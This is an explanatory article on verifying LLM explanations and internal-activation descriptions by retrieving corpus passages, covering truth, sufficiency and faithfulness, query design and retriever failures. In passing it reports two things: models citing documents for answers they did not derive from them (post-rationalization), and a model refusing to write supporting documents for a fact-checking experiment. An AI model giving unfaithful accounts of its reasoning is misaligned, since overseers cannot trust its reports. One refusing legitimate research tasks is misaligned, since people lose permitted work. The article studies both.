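# Retrieving text that supports or contradicts a model's explanation

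## What an explanation claims and how text can bear on it

A large language model is a program that produces text, and it can produce a reason for an answer as easily as the answer itself. Researchers have also built tools that describe, in ordinary words, what happens inside such a model while it runs. Both kinds of output are explanations, meaning text that gives the reason for a model's output or the meaning of one of its internal states. An explanation may be false, or it may state something true that played no part in producing the output. One way to check an explanation is to search a fixed body of text for passages that agree or disagree with it, much as a fact-checker does with a newspaper article, and then judge how strongly those passages count as evidence. The second step is harder, because a good search program will find something that resembles almost any claim.

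### Stated reasons and internal descriptions

The more familiar kind of explanation is the model's own stated reasons. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the term self-explanation for an account that a person prompts a model to generate along with its answer. Examples include a chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, and a citation that the model writes together with the answer. These explanations are also model output, and nothing guarantees that they match how the model produced the answer.

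Other explanations describe the inside of the model. A model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer. A neuron is a single position in such a list. A feature is a pattern across many positions (geometrically, a direction). Researchers find features with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation from only a few such directions. To label a neuron or feature, a person or a second model reads the passages on which it is most active and writes down what they have in common, for instance "Texas". Researchers then grade the label by how well it predicts activity on further text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that this test cannot distinguish a label for what the feature does from a label for something that merely correlates with it. The OpenAI team that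 first automated the procedure had already acknowledged this limitation.

A newer method describes a whole activation in a few lines of prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from two copies of a model. One learns to turn an activation into English text, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards a close reconstruction, with an added penalty that keeps the wording readable, but it does not reward truth. The finished systems recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. Šekrst and Geld object that this measures the wrong thing. A text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still misdescribe what the activation does, just as a nickname can identify a person without describing them.

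### Truth, sufficiency and faithfulness

An explanation usually makes several claims, which are statements that someone could check separately. A checker may want to know whether the claims are true, whether they are sufficient, meaning that the answer follows from them, or whether they are faithful, meaning that they describe what led the model to its output. Claims can have one of these properties without having the others.

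An explanation can be sufficient to support an answer and still be false. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) is a question-answering system that searches for premises from which a candidate answer follows. It produces premises even when the answer is false, for example that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. The inference is valid, but the second premise is false. To train the system to distinguish bad premises from bad inferences, the team had crowdworkers judge the two separately in 3,673 proofs of false answers. Entailer then tests each premise by prompting the model to judge whether it is true. This catches only the falsehoods that the model labels false, which is a good reason to check premises against outside text.

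Explanations can also be true and fall short of the answer. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, give sufficiency an exact form. With a premise *p*, a set of explanatory sentences *E* and a conclusion *h*, the explanation is logically valid if and only if

*p* ∪ *E* ⊨ *h*,

that is, if *h* cannot be false while *p* and every sentence in *E* are true. From "a woman is playing the violin" a computer cannot derive "a woman is playing an instrument" until the explanation supplies the sentence "a violin is an instrument". People leave out such steps all the time. When the team used the language model GPT-4 to translate explanations into logic and a theorem prover to check them, 36 per cent passed as first written on a dataset with one explanatory sentence per item. On a dataset with up to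 sixteen sentences, 2 per cent passed. Some of the failures were errors in the translation, so these figures make the explanations look worse than they are.

Wallat and colleagues give an example of an explanation that is true but possibly unfaithful. A model receives retrieved documents along with a question about the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin", and cites a document that says so. The citation is correct, but the output would be the same whether the model took the answer from the document or already had it from training and attached a matching document. They call the second case post-rationalization, and it accounted for up to 57 per cent of the citations in their experiment. They therefore count a citation as faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it.

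In the wider sense used here, a description can be faithful to the model even when what the model represents is wrong. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained from its activations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker because of spurious cues. Though inaccurate about the user, the descriptions were informative about the model and led the team to a fault in the training data, where prompts had been translated into English but their replies had not.

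Papers use these words inconsistently. Tafjord and colleagues call a chain of reasoning "faithful" when the answer follows from it, which is sufficiency, and "truthful" when the model affirms the premises, whether or not they are true. Work on citations often calls an answer faithful if the cited document supports it. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, distinguish what an explanation shows about how the model reached its prediction from whether a correct explanation indicates a correct prediction. They measured the second. For a sample of scientific claims, they scored the overlap between the evidence GPT-4 quoted and the evidence human annotators had marked, from 0 to 1. The score was 0.76 where GPT-4's verdict was right and 0.11 where it was wrong. On a set of health questions, the gap was small (0.37 against 0.29)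 and not statistically significant. A bad explanation often suggests that the answer is wrong, but right answers with bad explanations are also fairly common.

### A spoon in hot soup

Suppose someone asks a model why the handle of a steel spoon standing in hot soup gets hot sooner than the handle of a wooden one. The model replies:

- (a) steel conducts heat far better than wood;
- (b) steel has a higher specific heat capacity than wood;
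- (c) so heat reaches the steel handle sooner.

The answer is right. For the reasons, the physical values are easy to find. The American Wood Council's *What is the thermal conductivity of wood and how does it compare* (2021) gives the conductivities of structural softwood and steel, and a course table from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, UNLV's *Heat capacities of common materials*, gives densities and specific heat capacities. Converted to metric units, with the last row calculated from the two above it, they are:

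| Property | Wood | Steel |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal conductivity, W/(m·K) | 0.10–0.14 | 45 |
| Specific heat capacity, J/(g·K) | 2.4 | 0.50 |
| Density, g/cm³ | 0.72 | 7.8 |
| Heat capacity per volume, J/(cm³·K) | 1.7 | 3.9 |

Claim (a) is true by a factor of more than 300. Spoons are usually stainless steel, which conducts heat about a third as well as the steel in the table, but the factor is still over 100. Claim (b) is false. Specific heat capacity is the heat needed to warm one gram of a material by one degree, and wood needs nearly five times as much as steel. Published values for wood run from about 1.2 to 2.9, depending on moisture and species, and even the lowest is more than twice the value for steel.

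Suppose a search for text on claim (b) returns this passage: "A cubic centimetre of steel stores more than twice as much heat per degree as a cubic centimetre of wood." The passage is true, as the last row of the table shows, but it doesn't support claim (b), which is about heat per gram rather than per unit volume. Steel stores more heat by volume only because it is about eleven times as dense as wood. A hurried reader would still count the passage as confirmation, because it has the same two materials, the same subject and the same direction of comparison as the claim.

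Claim (b) would not help the answer even if it were true. The speed at which a change of temperature spreads through a material depends on its thermal diffusivity,

α = *k* / (ρ*c*),

where *k* is the conductivity, ρ the density and *c* the specific heat capacity. Since *c* stands below the line, a higher specific heat capacity slows the spread. Claim (c) holds because steel's advantage in conductivity swamps its larger heat capacity per volume: on the table's figures α is about 11 mm²/s for steel and less than 0.1 mm²/s for wood. Wood conducts somewhat better along the grain, the direction in which a handle usually runs, and this narrows the gap without closing it.

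So the explanation contains one false claim, and the true claim, (a), is not quite enough without the heat capacity values and a rule relating diffusivity to how long a handle takes to warm. A table of physical constants cannot show whether any of the explanation is faithful. The model may have reached its answer through something like claim (a), through claim (b), or by repeating the familiar fact that metal spoons get hot and adding some physics afterwards.

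### What a passage can be evidence of

The corpus is the body of text to be searched, such as an encyclopedia, a set of textbooks or a model's training data. It stays fixed during the search. A passage is a short stretch of the corpus, from a sentence to a paragraph long. The retriever is the program that ranks passages for a query, by shared words or by closeness of meaning. A verification passage is a passage retrieved to check a claim, whether it supports or contradicts the claim.

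A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is true. For example, "Steel conducts heat hundreds of times better than wood" entails claim (a). A passage contradicts a claim if the two cannot both be true, as "gram for gram, wood takes more heat to warm than steel" contradicts claim (b). Most passages do neither. The sentence about cubic centimetres, for example, resembles the claim but neither entails nor contradicts it.

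Annotators tend to be less strict than these definitions. One claim in Elbakian and Carton's data is that gene expression hardly varies among genetically identical cells. The matching sentence reports that such cells, in a shared environment, can differ markedly in their observable traits. The human label, "contradict", is sensible but rests on the assumption that the differences come from gene expression. GPT-4 chose the same label when it received only that sentence, but when it received the longer document, it missed the sentence and answered that there was no information.

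An axiom is a statement that a proof takes as given. The system of Quan and colleagues turns "a violin is an instrument" into the axiom ∀*x* (Violin(*x*) → Instrument(*x*)), which the theorem prover may then use. The prover checks the steps from the axioms to the conclusion, but not whether the axioms are true. Given the axioms "animals have six legs" and "rabbits are animals", it would accept a proof that rabbits have six legs.

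The choice of text therefore depends on the question. An encyclopedia or a handbook can help show whether a claim is true, but it contains nothing about how a particular model arrived at that claim. A set of axioms can help test whether an explanation is sufficient, by adding them to the explanation and checking whether the answer then follows. To test faithfulness, the text needs some connection to the model itself, and two kinds of text have one.

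Training data is the more obvious of the two. It can show where a behaviour came from, as it did with the Russian replies. If the model in the spoon example had been trained on many sentences that wrongly say steel has a high specific heat capacity, that would help explain where claim (b) came from, but it would not show that the model relied on the claim when it answered.

The other sort is text paired with the activations it produced, which lets a checker test a label. A feature labelled "heat conduction" should be active on passages about heat conduction and inactive on passages about other subjects, such as electrical wiring. A label that passes may still name only a correlate, and the stronger test is to change the model. Šekrst and Geld take as their standard an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas.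 A feature they had labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Searching text can suggest which feature to test this way, but it does not replace the experiment.

Descriptions of activations also make claims about the model's input, which anyone with the input can check. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a description contains the false claim that the input included the words "Wearing my white jacket". Claims about the model's internal reasoning are much harder to check because there is no such text to compare them with. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for themes rather than single claims, and looks for independent confirmation before relying on them.

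In practice the work runs in this order:

1. Split the explanation into claims, and decide whether truth, sufficiency or faithfulness is at issue for each.
2. Choose a corpus that can inform that question, and word the queries.
3. Retrieve passages, looking for disagreement as well as agreement.
4. Judge whether each passage entails the claim, contradicts it or only resembles it.
5. Weigh the passages as evidence, or use them as axioms in a proof.
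6. Put claims that are known to be false through the same search, to learn how often it finds support by accident.
7. Report what the passages show, and for which question.

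## Choosing the corpus and wording the queries

To check whether a claim about the world is true, a checker can search a table of constants, an encyclopedia, a database of scientific abstracts or the open web. The model's training data can also be searched, but it is better suited to finding where a claim came from. A search can return only what the corpus contains, and the wording of the query affects which parts of the corpus it returns.

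### What each corpus covers

Curated lists are the easiest to trust. The table of constants for the spoon example gives explicit units, and a reader can settle a claim about specific heat capacity in a minute. It has no entry on how long a spoon handle takes to warm, so a reader cannot use it to settle claim (c). An encyclopedia covers far more subjects in less depth. Databases of abstracts go deeper, but later research may have overturned the findings in any of them. The web has the widest coverage and the least consistent quality.

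Stammbach, Zhang and Ash (2021), in *The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking*, kept one fact-checking program fixed and changed what it searched: the opening summaries of 5.5 million Wikipedia articles, 77 million scientific abstracts, 2 million New York Times articles, or Google results. Across six sets of claims, the program usually did best with the corpus closest in subject to the claims, though no corpus was best for every set. For the claim that the main greenhouse gas is water vapour, the program retrieved several Wikipedia sentences about water vapour and feedback, and returned the verdict "not enough info". When it searched the scientific abstracts, it found one that described water vapour as the most abundant and powerful greenhouse gas.

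Pooling all the corpora worked about as well as using the closest one, and sometimes worse. Only the five top-scoring sentences reached the verdict step, so a bigger pool also meant more competition for those places. Stammbach and colleagues found a way to choose a corpus in advance, even without claims whose truth was already known. The program scores each sentence for how likely it is to be evidence on the claim, and these scores predicted which corpus would work well, while a simple measure of shared words did not.

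Different corpora can return conflicting evidence on the same health claim. Vladika and Matthes (2024), in *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, searched Wikipedia, Google and 20.6 million abstracts from PubMed, a biomedical research database. They scored the resulting verdicts from 0 to 100 with a measure that combines precision and recall. When they searched by meaning, verdicts based on Wikipedia scored higher than those based on PubMed on everyday health questions (76.5 to 72.0), while PubMed led by little more than a point on claims from research papers. For the question of whether ginkgo relieves tinnitus, the PubMed search returned a 1998 abstract that described ginkgo as an extract used for tinnitus and other complaints, and the program took this as support. The Wikipedia passage cited systematic reviews that had found no evidence of a benefit.

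Google scored highest on the research claims, at 82.7 and 78.5, but Vladika and Matthes call this an artefact. A likely reason is that a web search can find the paper a claim came from. They also note that the snippets in Google's results often contain a website's verdict on the claim but no evidence for it. A checker who counts such a snippet as a verification passage is relying on the website's conclusion.

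### What an empty result means

In experiments by Stammbach and colleagues, low scores came mainly from failing to find the evidence and from giving verdicts on claims that the corpus could not settle. Mistaking support for refutation was a smaller problem. Anyone searching for passages will therefore get many empty results, which can mean either that the search missed the evidence or that the corpus cannot settle the claim.

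Vladika and Matthes left out every claim labeled "not enough information" because the datasets define the label differently. In one, it means that the dataset's own collection has no relevant document. In another, it means that medical experts found no conclusive evidence in any clinical trial, which is a finding about medicine rather than about the collection. *XAI-REFINE* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a brain-scan model's explanations against the literature and records verified null results separately from failed searches. If good studies looked for an effect and found none, any effect is probably small, whereas a failed search puts no limit on its size.

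| Corpus | Coverage | Reliability | What an empty result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated list | One narrow subject | High, if units and conditions match | The item is outside the list. This counts against the claim only if the list is complete |
| Encyclopedia | Many subjects, in little depth | Good where editors rely on reviews | The claim is too specialised or too obvious to include. Weak evidence against a supposedly famous fact |
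| Scientific abstracts | Deep, where research exists | Varies by study and date | Nobody has studied it, the result is only in the full paper, or the query used the wrong terms |
| Open web | Almost everything | Mixed, with much copying | Often a badly worded query |

### From an explanation to queries

The simplest query is the whole explanation, but the evidence for its parts may be in different places. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that reports both a prime minister's $50 billion stimulus and a fall in unemployment to 3.8 per cent. A program may also accept the whole explanation when it has evidence for only part of it, which *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lists as a recurring error. This could happen with the spoon explanation, because a search for all of it at once would probably return pages on why metal spoons get hot, which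 support (a) and (c) but don't mention (b).

The evidence that splitting claims helps is mixed. In *QuanTemp* (2024), which tests fact-checking of real-world numerical claims, splitting improved the score by 31.6 per cent. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for smaller specialised models, at two to four times the cost, and advises against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy. *DecMetrics* (2025) reports a slight loss and attributes it to a scoring rule that required support for every part, so one unsupported minor detail could make the whole claim count as unsupported.

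These results may conflict less than they seem to. In *MiniCheck* and *DecMetrics* the program already had the document to check against, so splitting could help only with reading it. In *QuanTemp* the program also had to find the evidence, as anyone searching a large corpus must. Someone checking an explanation also wants to learn which claim is false, which is another reason to split it.

A claim can be split too far. If claim (b) becomes "steel has a specific heat capacity" and "wood has a specific heat capacity", both parts are true, but the false comparison is lost. *QuanTemp* reports errors from splitting too finely as well as too little. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) shows that the measured degree of support for a text depends on how it is split, so a result such as "two of three claims supported" means little without the list of claims. Asking a model to repair its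 own list doesn't always work because, as *CREDENCE* notes, the model can create new compound claims while fixing the old ones.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fact in Fragments*, split a claim one step at a time. Their system extracts one small claim, searches for evidence, judges it, and uses the verdict and its reasons to extract the next. It stops when the small claims together cover the original. They argue that splitting everything in one pass follows a sentence's grammar more than its intent, and that the errors then accumulate. Their method suits an explanation whose later steps depend on earlier ones, as (c) does on (a), but a wrong early verdict can distort every later query.

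A query can also be worded as a question. *CoTEVer* (Kim, Joo and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-3, an early large language model, write its explanations as sub-questions and sub-answers. The tool sent each sub-question to Google without the sub-answer, ranked pieces of the top ten documents by closeness of meaning, and showed the results to a person, who rated and corrected each step. In 300 cases where the model's answer was wrong, the most common fault was a wrong fact (43 per cent), followed by outdated information (22 per cent) and insufficient knowledge (18 per cent).

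One of GPT-3's sub-questions was "What is the Hooke Sea?", and its sub-answer was a sea in Antarctica. The search returned a page about Hooke Crater, on Mars. A query that included the word "Antarctica" would have been more likely to return pages about Antarctic seas. The main advantage of using a question as the query is that it can leave the answer open. A question can still contain an assumption, as in the next sub-question, which was whether the Hooke Sea was dangerous.

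Sub-questions can also have the same gaps as the explanation. For the question of whether all crustaceans live in the ocean, GPT-3 produced sub-questions about crabs, lobsters and shrimp, but none about crustaceans that live elsewhere. The searches happened to return passages about freshwater crabs and shrimp. Otherwise, the retrieved text might have supported every sub-answer even though the conclusion was false.

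### Hypothetical documents

A claim may share few words with the passage that would settle it. One remedy is to have a language model write such a passage and use this hypothetical document as the query. The document has to resemble a real one, but it doesn't have to be true. For claim (b), an invented handbook entry with the right units and technical terms might retrieve a real table that a search using the claim itself would miss.

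*Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025) found, however, that on three fact-checking benchmarks the method helped on average only when the real evidence entailed the invented text, meaning that the model had already written something correct, possibly because the evidence was in its training data. According to the paper, this makes it doubtful that the gains would carry over to niche or new subjects. Checking an explanation adds another difficulty, because a model that has just produced claim (b) may well write a handbook entry in which steel has the higher value.

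Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, measured how much a slant in these documents matters. For each of 500 claims, they had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, write documents that supported the claim, documents that refuted it and documents that gave a balanced view. They ran a separate search with each kind and passed the results through the same steps to a verdict. To compare two sets of results, *A* and *B*, they used the Jaccard similarity,

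*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

which is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. It was 0.42 between the supporting and refuting searches and 0.56 between the refuting and balanced ones. If the sets are equally large, they share about 59 per cent of their items in the first case and 72 per cent in the second. The order of the shared items also differed.

The verdicts changed little. Supporting documents raised the share of "supported" verdicts by 4 percentage points, from 28.4 per cent, and lowered the share of "refuted" verdicts by the same amount. The refuting and balanced documents changed no category's share by more than 0.8 points. Bakke and Heggelund suggest that the verdict step may rely on a few key passages, or that the different passages meant much the same thing.

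That is reassuring about the totals, but changes in single verdicts can cancel out, and someone checking one explanation needs that one verdict to be right. In the example they trace from start to finish, a false claim about a politician was judged "conflicting evidence" with the supporting documents, "refuted" with either the refuting or the balanced documents, and "not enough evidence" with the original system's documents.

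For 94 of the 500 claims, the model unexpectedly refused at least once to write a supporting document, compared with 2 claims for refuting documents. When asked to support the claim that 5G causes COVID-19, it replied only that it could not help. A refusal is useless as a query, so the search for support was weakest on the most contentious claims. A checker who uses this method should read the generated documents before searching with them.

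### Searching with an answer in mind

A suspected answer can have a much larger effect when a model runs the search itself. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested 10 models on questions about invented people and events, each with its own set of a few dozen short documents. The models wrote their own queries to a keyword search tool and chose which results to open. In one experiment, three documents supported the right answer and three supported a wrong one. The user either only asked the question, or also said they tentatively believed the wrong answer and asked the model to check.

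The table gives the fall in percentage points when the user suggested the wrong answer. Counter-evidence here means a document that supports the right answer. "Found" means the document appeared in the search results, and "opened" means the model then read it in full.

| Model | Correct answers | Counter-evidence found | Counter-evidence opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
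| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy. Xiao and Yu excluded Claude Fable 5 because too many of its responses were missing. The other models failed at different points. The two GPT-5.6 models mostly stopped finding the counter-evidence. Qwen3-Next usually found it but didn't open it, while MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku mostly opened it but still gave more wrong answers.

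The wording of Luna's queries may explain why it found so little. The share of queries containing the suggested name rose from 14 to 79 per cent. Because the search tool matches words, a query that contains the suspected answer tends to return pages that contain it too, whether or not the model prefers that answer. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the model's preference.

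Telling models to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis raised Luna's accuracy by 30 points and Sol's by 40, and both models also opened more counter-evidence. But MiniMax opened counter-evidence 7 points more often and became 10.5 points less accurate, while GLM-5's accuracy rose 30.1 points even though it opened counter-evidence hardly more often. Xiao and Yu tested only six models and call these tests exploratory.

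Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, got more consistent gains from a similar idea in a different task. They adapted a classic psychology experiment in which a player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, and must find the rule behind them by proposing other triples. A player who suspects "even numbers going up by two" may test 8, 10, 12, get a yes, and learn little. Testing 1, 2, 3 is more useful, because a yes rules the guess out. The team tried two kinds of prompt. The first told models to build triples opposite to the last in some respect, and the second had them track a rule and its complement together. Among the six models that reasoned at length before answering, average success rose from 42 to 56 per cent. Results were mixed for the models without such reasoning, and the second prompt cut the success rate of one, Qwen3-32B, from 33 to 10 per cent.

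The two studies are compatible. In the number game, every test gets a reliable yes or no, so one well-chosen test can rule out a wrong guess. In the artificial worlds, early first-hand records supported the right answer and later records supported the wrong one, and a model could read both and trust the later ones. Real corpora are more like the artificial worlds. Searching for opposing passages makes a checker more likely to find them, but someone still has to judge them.

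### Neutral, supporting and opposing queries

Qiao and colleagues deal with the problem before the search starts. Their model predicts a person's age from brain scans, and an explanation of it might be that predicted age rises with a certain pattern of connections in the hippocampus among people aged 60 to 80. The system turns this into a question about how that pattern varies with age in a comparable population. The question keeps the quantity, the population and the type of measurement but leaves out the direction, size and reliability of the reported effect, so it doesn't steer the search toward text that repeats the model's finding.

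When the team gave the search the model's direction and size, the average error of the final age predictions rose from 4.38 to 4.68 years. This evidence is indirect, because the error measures the final predictions rather than the retrieved passages, and removing any of the other parts the team tested also raised it. Even with a neutral question, the system sometimes misjudged how widely the evidence applied. A reviewer who audited 37 of its literature records agreed with its reading of the evidence in 31, but agreed with its assessment of how widely the evidence applied in only 23 of the 33 comparable cases. Where they disagreed, the system had typically applied a finding about a broad brain network to a particular family of connections.

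A neutral query may also return general overviews and miss the best passages on either side. It therefore makes sense to combine it with a supporting and an opposing query:

1. Rewrite each claim so that it can stand alone, with its comparison, units and conditions.
2. For the neutral query, keep the quantities and conditions and remove the direction, the size and any sign of the model's confidence.
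3. For the supporting query, use words that a source would use if the claim were true. For the opposing query, use words that a source would use if it were false.
4. Run all three on the same corpus, keep the same number of passages from each, and record which query found which passage.
5. Merge and shuffle the passages, and have someone judge them without seeing which query found them.
6. If only the supporting query finds support, try new wordings or another corpus before relying on it. If nothing turns up, record the corpus, the date and the queries, and leave the claim open.

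Swapping the two nouns is not enough in step 3. A retriever that only counts shared words ignores word order, so it returns the same list for "steel has a higher specific heat capacity than wood" and "wood has a higher specific heat capacity than steel".

The shuffling in step 5 is based on another experiment by Xiao and Yu. When models chose which documents to open, putting a document supporting the wrong answer first in the results, ahead of one supporting the right answer, detectably increased wrong answers in nine of ten models, by 7.6 to 66 points. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, the order had a detectable effect on only one. The two conditions differed in other ways too, but shuffling takes almost no effort.

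For the spoon explanation, the queries might be:

| Claim | Neutral | Supporting | Opposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | thermal conductivity of steel and wood | steel conducts heat far better than wood | wood is as good a conductor as metal |
| (b) | specific heat capacity of steel and wood, per gram | steel has a higher specific heat capacity than wood | metals have a low specific heat compared with timber |
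| (c) | what determines how fast heat spreads along a steel or wooden handle | metal spoon handle heats up quickly in soup | wooden spoon gets hot before a metal one |

The supporting query for (b) could easily return the misleading passage about cubic centimetres, while the neutral query is worded to find the two values per gram that show the claim is false. The neutral query for (c) may return text about thermal diffusivity, which the explanation should mention but doesn't.

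## Finding passages that are close in meaning and passages that disagree

A retriever has to compare a query with every passage in the corpus, so its first pass must be fast. Most systems score all the passages with a simple formula, keep the best few hundred, and give those to a slower model that processes each one together with the query. Both stages favour text on the same subject as the query, so the results mix passages that agree with it and passages that disagree. A checker needs the passages that disagree to expose a false claim such as (b).

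### Scoring by shared words

The standard formula for shared words is BM25, which dates from the 1990s. For a query *q* and a passage *d*,

score(*q*, *d*) = Σ IDF(*t*) × *f*(*k*₁ + 1) / (*f* + *k*₁(1 − *b* + *b*|*d*|/*L*)).

The sum runs over the words *t* of the query. The number of times *t* occurs in the passage is *f*, the passage has |*d*| words, and *L* is the average length of a passage in the corpus. The constant *k*₁ sets how soon further repetitions of a word stop adding to the score, and *b* sets how strongly the formula marks down long passages. For their searches of medical abstracts, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Negation is Not Semantic*, kept their software's default values, 0.9 and 0.4. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight:

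IDF(*t*) = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5)),

where *N* is the number of passages in the corpus and *n* the number that contain *t*. In a corpus of 10,000 passages, a word that occurs in 200 of them has a weight of 3.9, and a word that occurs in 1,000 has a weight of 2.3. BM25 is quick and easy to inspect, but it gives a passage about "timber" no credit for a query about "wood".

### Scoring by meaning

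Dense retrieval can match "timber" with "wood". It works in three steps:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns every passage into a vector (a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers), and an index stores the vectors.
2. The encoder turns the query into a vector of the same length.
3. The index computes the cosine between the query vector *u* and each passage vector *v*, cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖‖*v*‖), and returns the *k* passages with the highest values. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

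The table shows how three passages might score for claim (b), "steel has a higher specific heat capacity than wood". The scores come from invented word counts and vectors.

| Passage | Relation to claim (b) | BM25 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel has a higher specific heat capacity than wood. | Supports | 19.8 | 1.00 |
| Wood has a higher specific heat capacity than steel. | Contradicts | 19.8 | 0.96 |
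| Gram for gram, it takes more heat to warm steel than timber. | Supports | 7.1 | 0.93 |

For BM25, suppose 200 of 10,000 passages contain "steel", 200 "capacity", 300 "wood", 400 "heat", 500 "specific" and 1,000 "higher", and the program ignores common words such as "than". If the passages are of average length and use each query word at most once, the long fraction in the formula equals 1 for every matching word, so the score is the sum of those words' IDF weights. For the cosine, suppose the claim and the first passage both have the vector (5, 5, 1), the second passage has (5, 5, −1) and the third has (7, 3, 1). The last number in each vector represents which material has the higher value.

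The contradicting passage scores the same as a word-for-word copy of the claim under BM25, and it scores higher than the reworded supporting passage under both methods. Real dense vectors have no single number that represents the direction of a comparison, but *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that shared wording can distort their similarity too.

### Reading the query and passage together

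A reranker reorders the passages from the first pass. It is usually a cross-encoder, a model that reads the query and one passage together and returns a score. A general language model can also rerank passages if it is prompted with a list to sort. Either can detect which material a sentence puts first, but both need much more computation than comparing stored vectors. *SPARSECL* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that a small cross-encoder took 0.88 seconds for 100 documents, against 0.003 seconds for a calculation on stored vectors. At that speed, the cross-encoder would need about two and a half hours per query for a million passages.

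Shared words can also mislead rerankers. *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities* (Hagström, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared six rerankers with BM25. On search-engine questions with passages from Wikipedia, GPT-4o put a correct passage first 85 per cent of the time and BM25 46 per cent. On fact-checked claims with text from the web, which is closer to checking an explanation, the best rerankers reached only 73 per cent, against 66 for BM25. All six matched BM25's first choice more often than they matched the human labels. They tended to fail where an irrelevant passage shared more words with the claim than the relevant one. A prompt written for fact-checking raised GPT-4o to 83 per cent, so it helps to tell a reranker what counts as relevant.

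### Small edits that reverse the meaning

Encoders often fail to separate passages that differ only in a number. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 encoders questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two candidate answers, one saying that an investor owns 20 per cent and the other 5 per cent. On average, the encoders placed the right answer closer to the question 54 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50. The best did much better on some formats, reaching 74 per cent on decimals such as 0.8, but accuracy on four-digit whole numbers was at chance. Deng and colleagues think that training concentrates on the meaning of whole sentences and overlooks such details. As a remedy, *NumColBERT* (2026) trains the retriever to move passages closer to a query if they meet its numerical condition and further away if they violate it.

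Retrievers have similar trouble with negation. Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, tested retrievers on pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, with one query for each document. A retriever gets a pair right only if it ranks the correct document first for both queries, so random ordering scores 25 per cent.

| Type of retriever | Score on NevIR, per cent |
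|---|---|
| TF-IDF, a simple relative of BM25 | 2 |
| Dense, one vector per text (16 models) | 6.5 to 39 |
| Cross-encoders (11 models) | 25 to 65 |
| OpenAI's o3-mini as a reranker | 77 |
| People | 100 |

A retriever can score below 25 per cent because, if it overlooks the negation, it prefers the same document for both queries and fails the pair. Training on such pairs raised one dense retriever's score to about 50 per cent but made it worse at ordinary search, and the improvement did not carry over to queries that exclude something, such as "flowers other than tulips". In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025) found that models learn NevIR faster from training data balanced across types of negation.

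Newer encoders have not solved the problem. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) took documents that support a fact and had a language model rewrite the supporting sentence to say the opposite. Where the edit changed less than 2 per cent of the document, two recent encoders scored the original higher in 58 and 56 per cent of pairs, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. BM25 did so in 84 per cent.

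Word matching does best on this test and worst on NevIR. BM25 doesn't represent what an edit means, and the queries in this test named only the topic, not either version of the fact, so its preference between the versions probably reflects words that the edit removed or added. A fixed preference is useless on NevIR, where the right document changes with the query.

### What one vector cannot represent

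Some limits hold for any encoder that gives each text a single vector. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider a corpus of *n* passages and suppose that for every possible set of *k* passages, some query should return exactly that set. They also require each wanted passage to outscore each unwanted one by at least 2γ. The vectors then need at least

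*d* ≥ ln C(*n*, *k*) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

dimensions, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of possible sets. The reason is that queries for different sets must have vectors at least 2γ apart, and a space with few dimensions has room for only so many. With γ = 0.1 and a million passages, sets of 100 need at least 425 dimensions and sets of 1,000 need 3,296. Web-scale systems mostly use fewer than 1,000, and the largest research encoders about 4,096. The true requirement is probably higher still. In a small case where the formula gives 4, vectors that the team fitted directly to the test answers needed more than 18.

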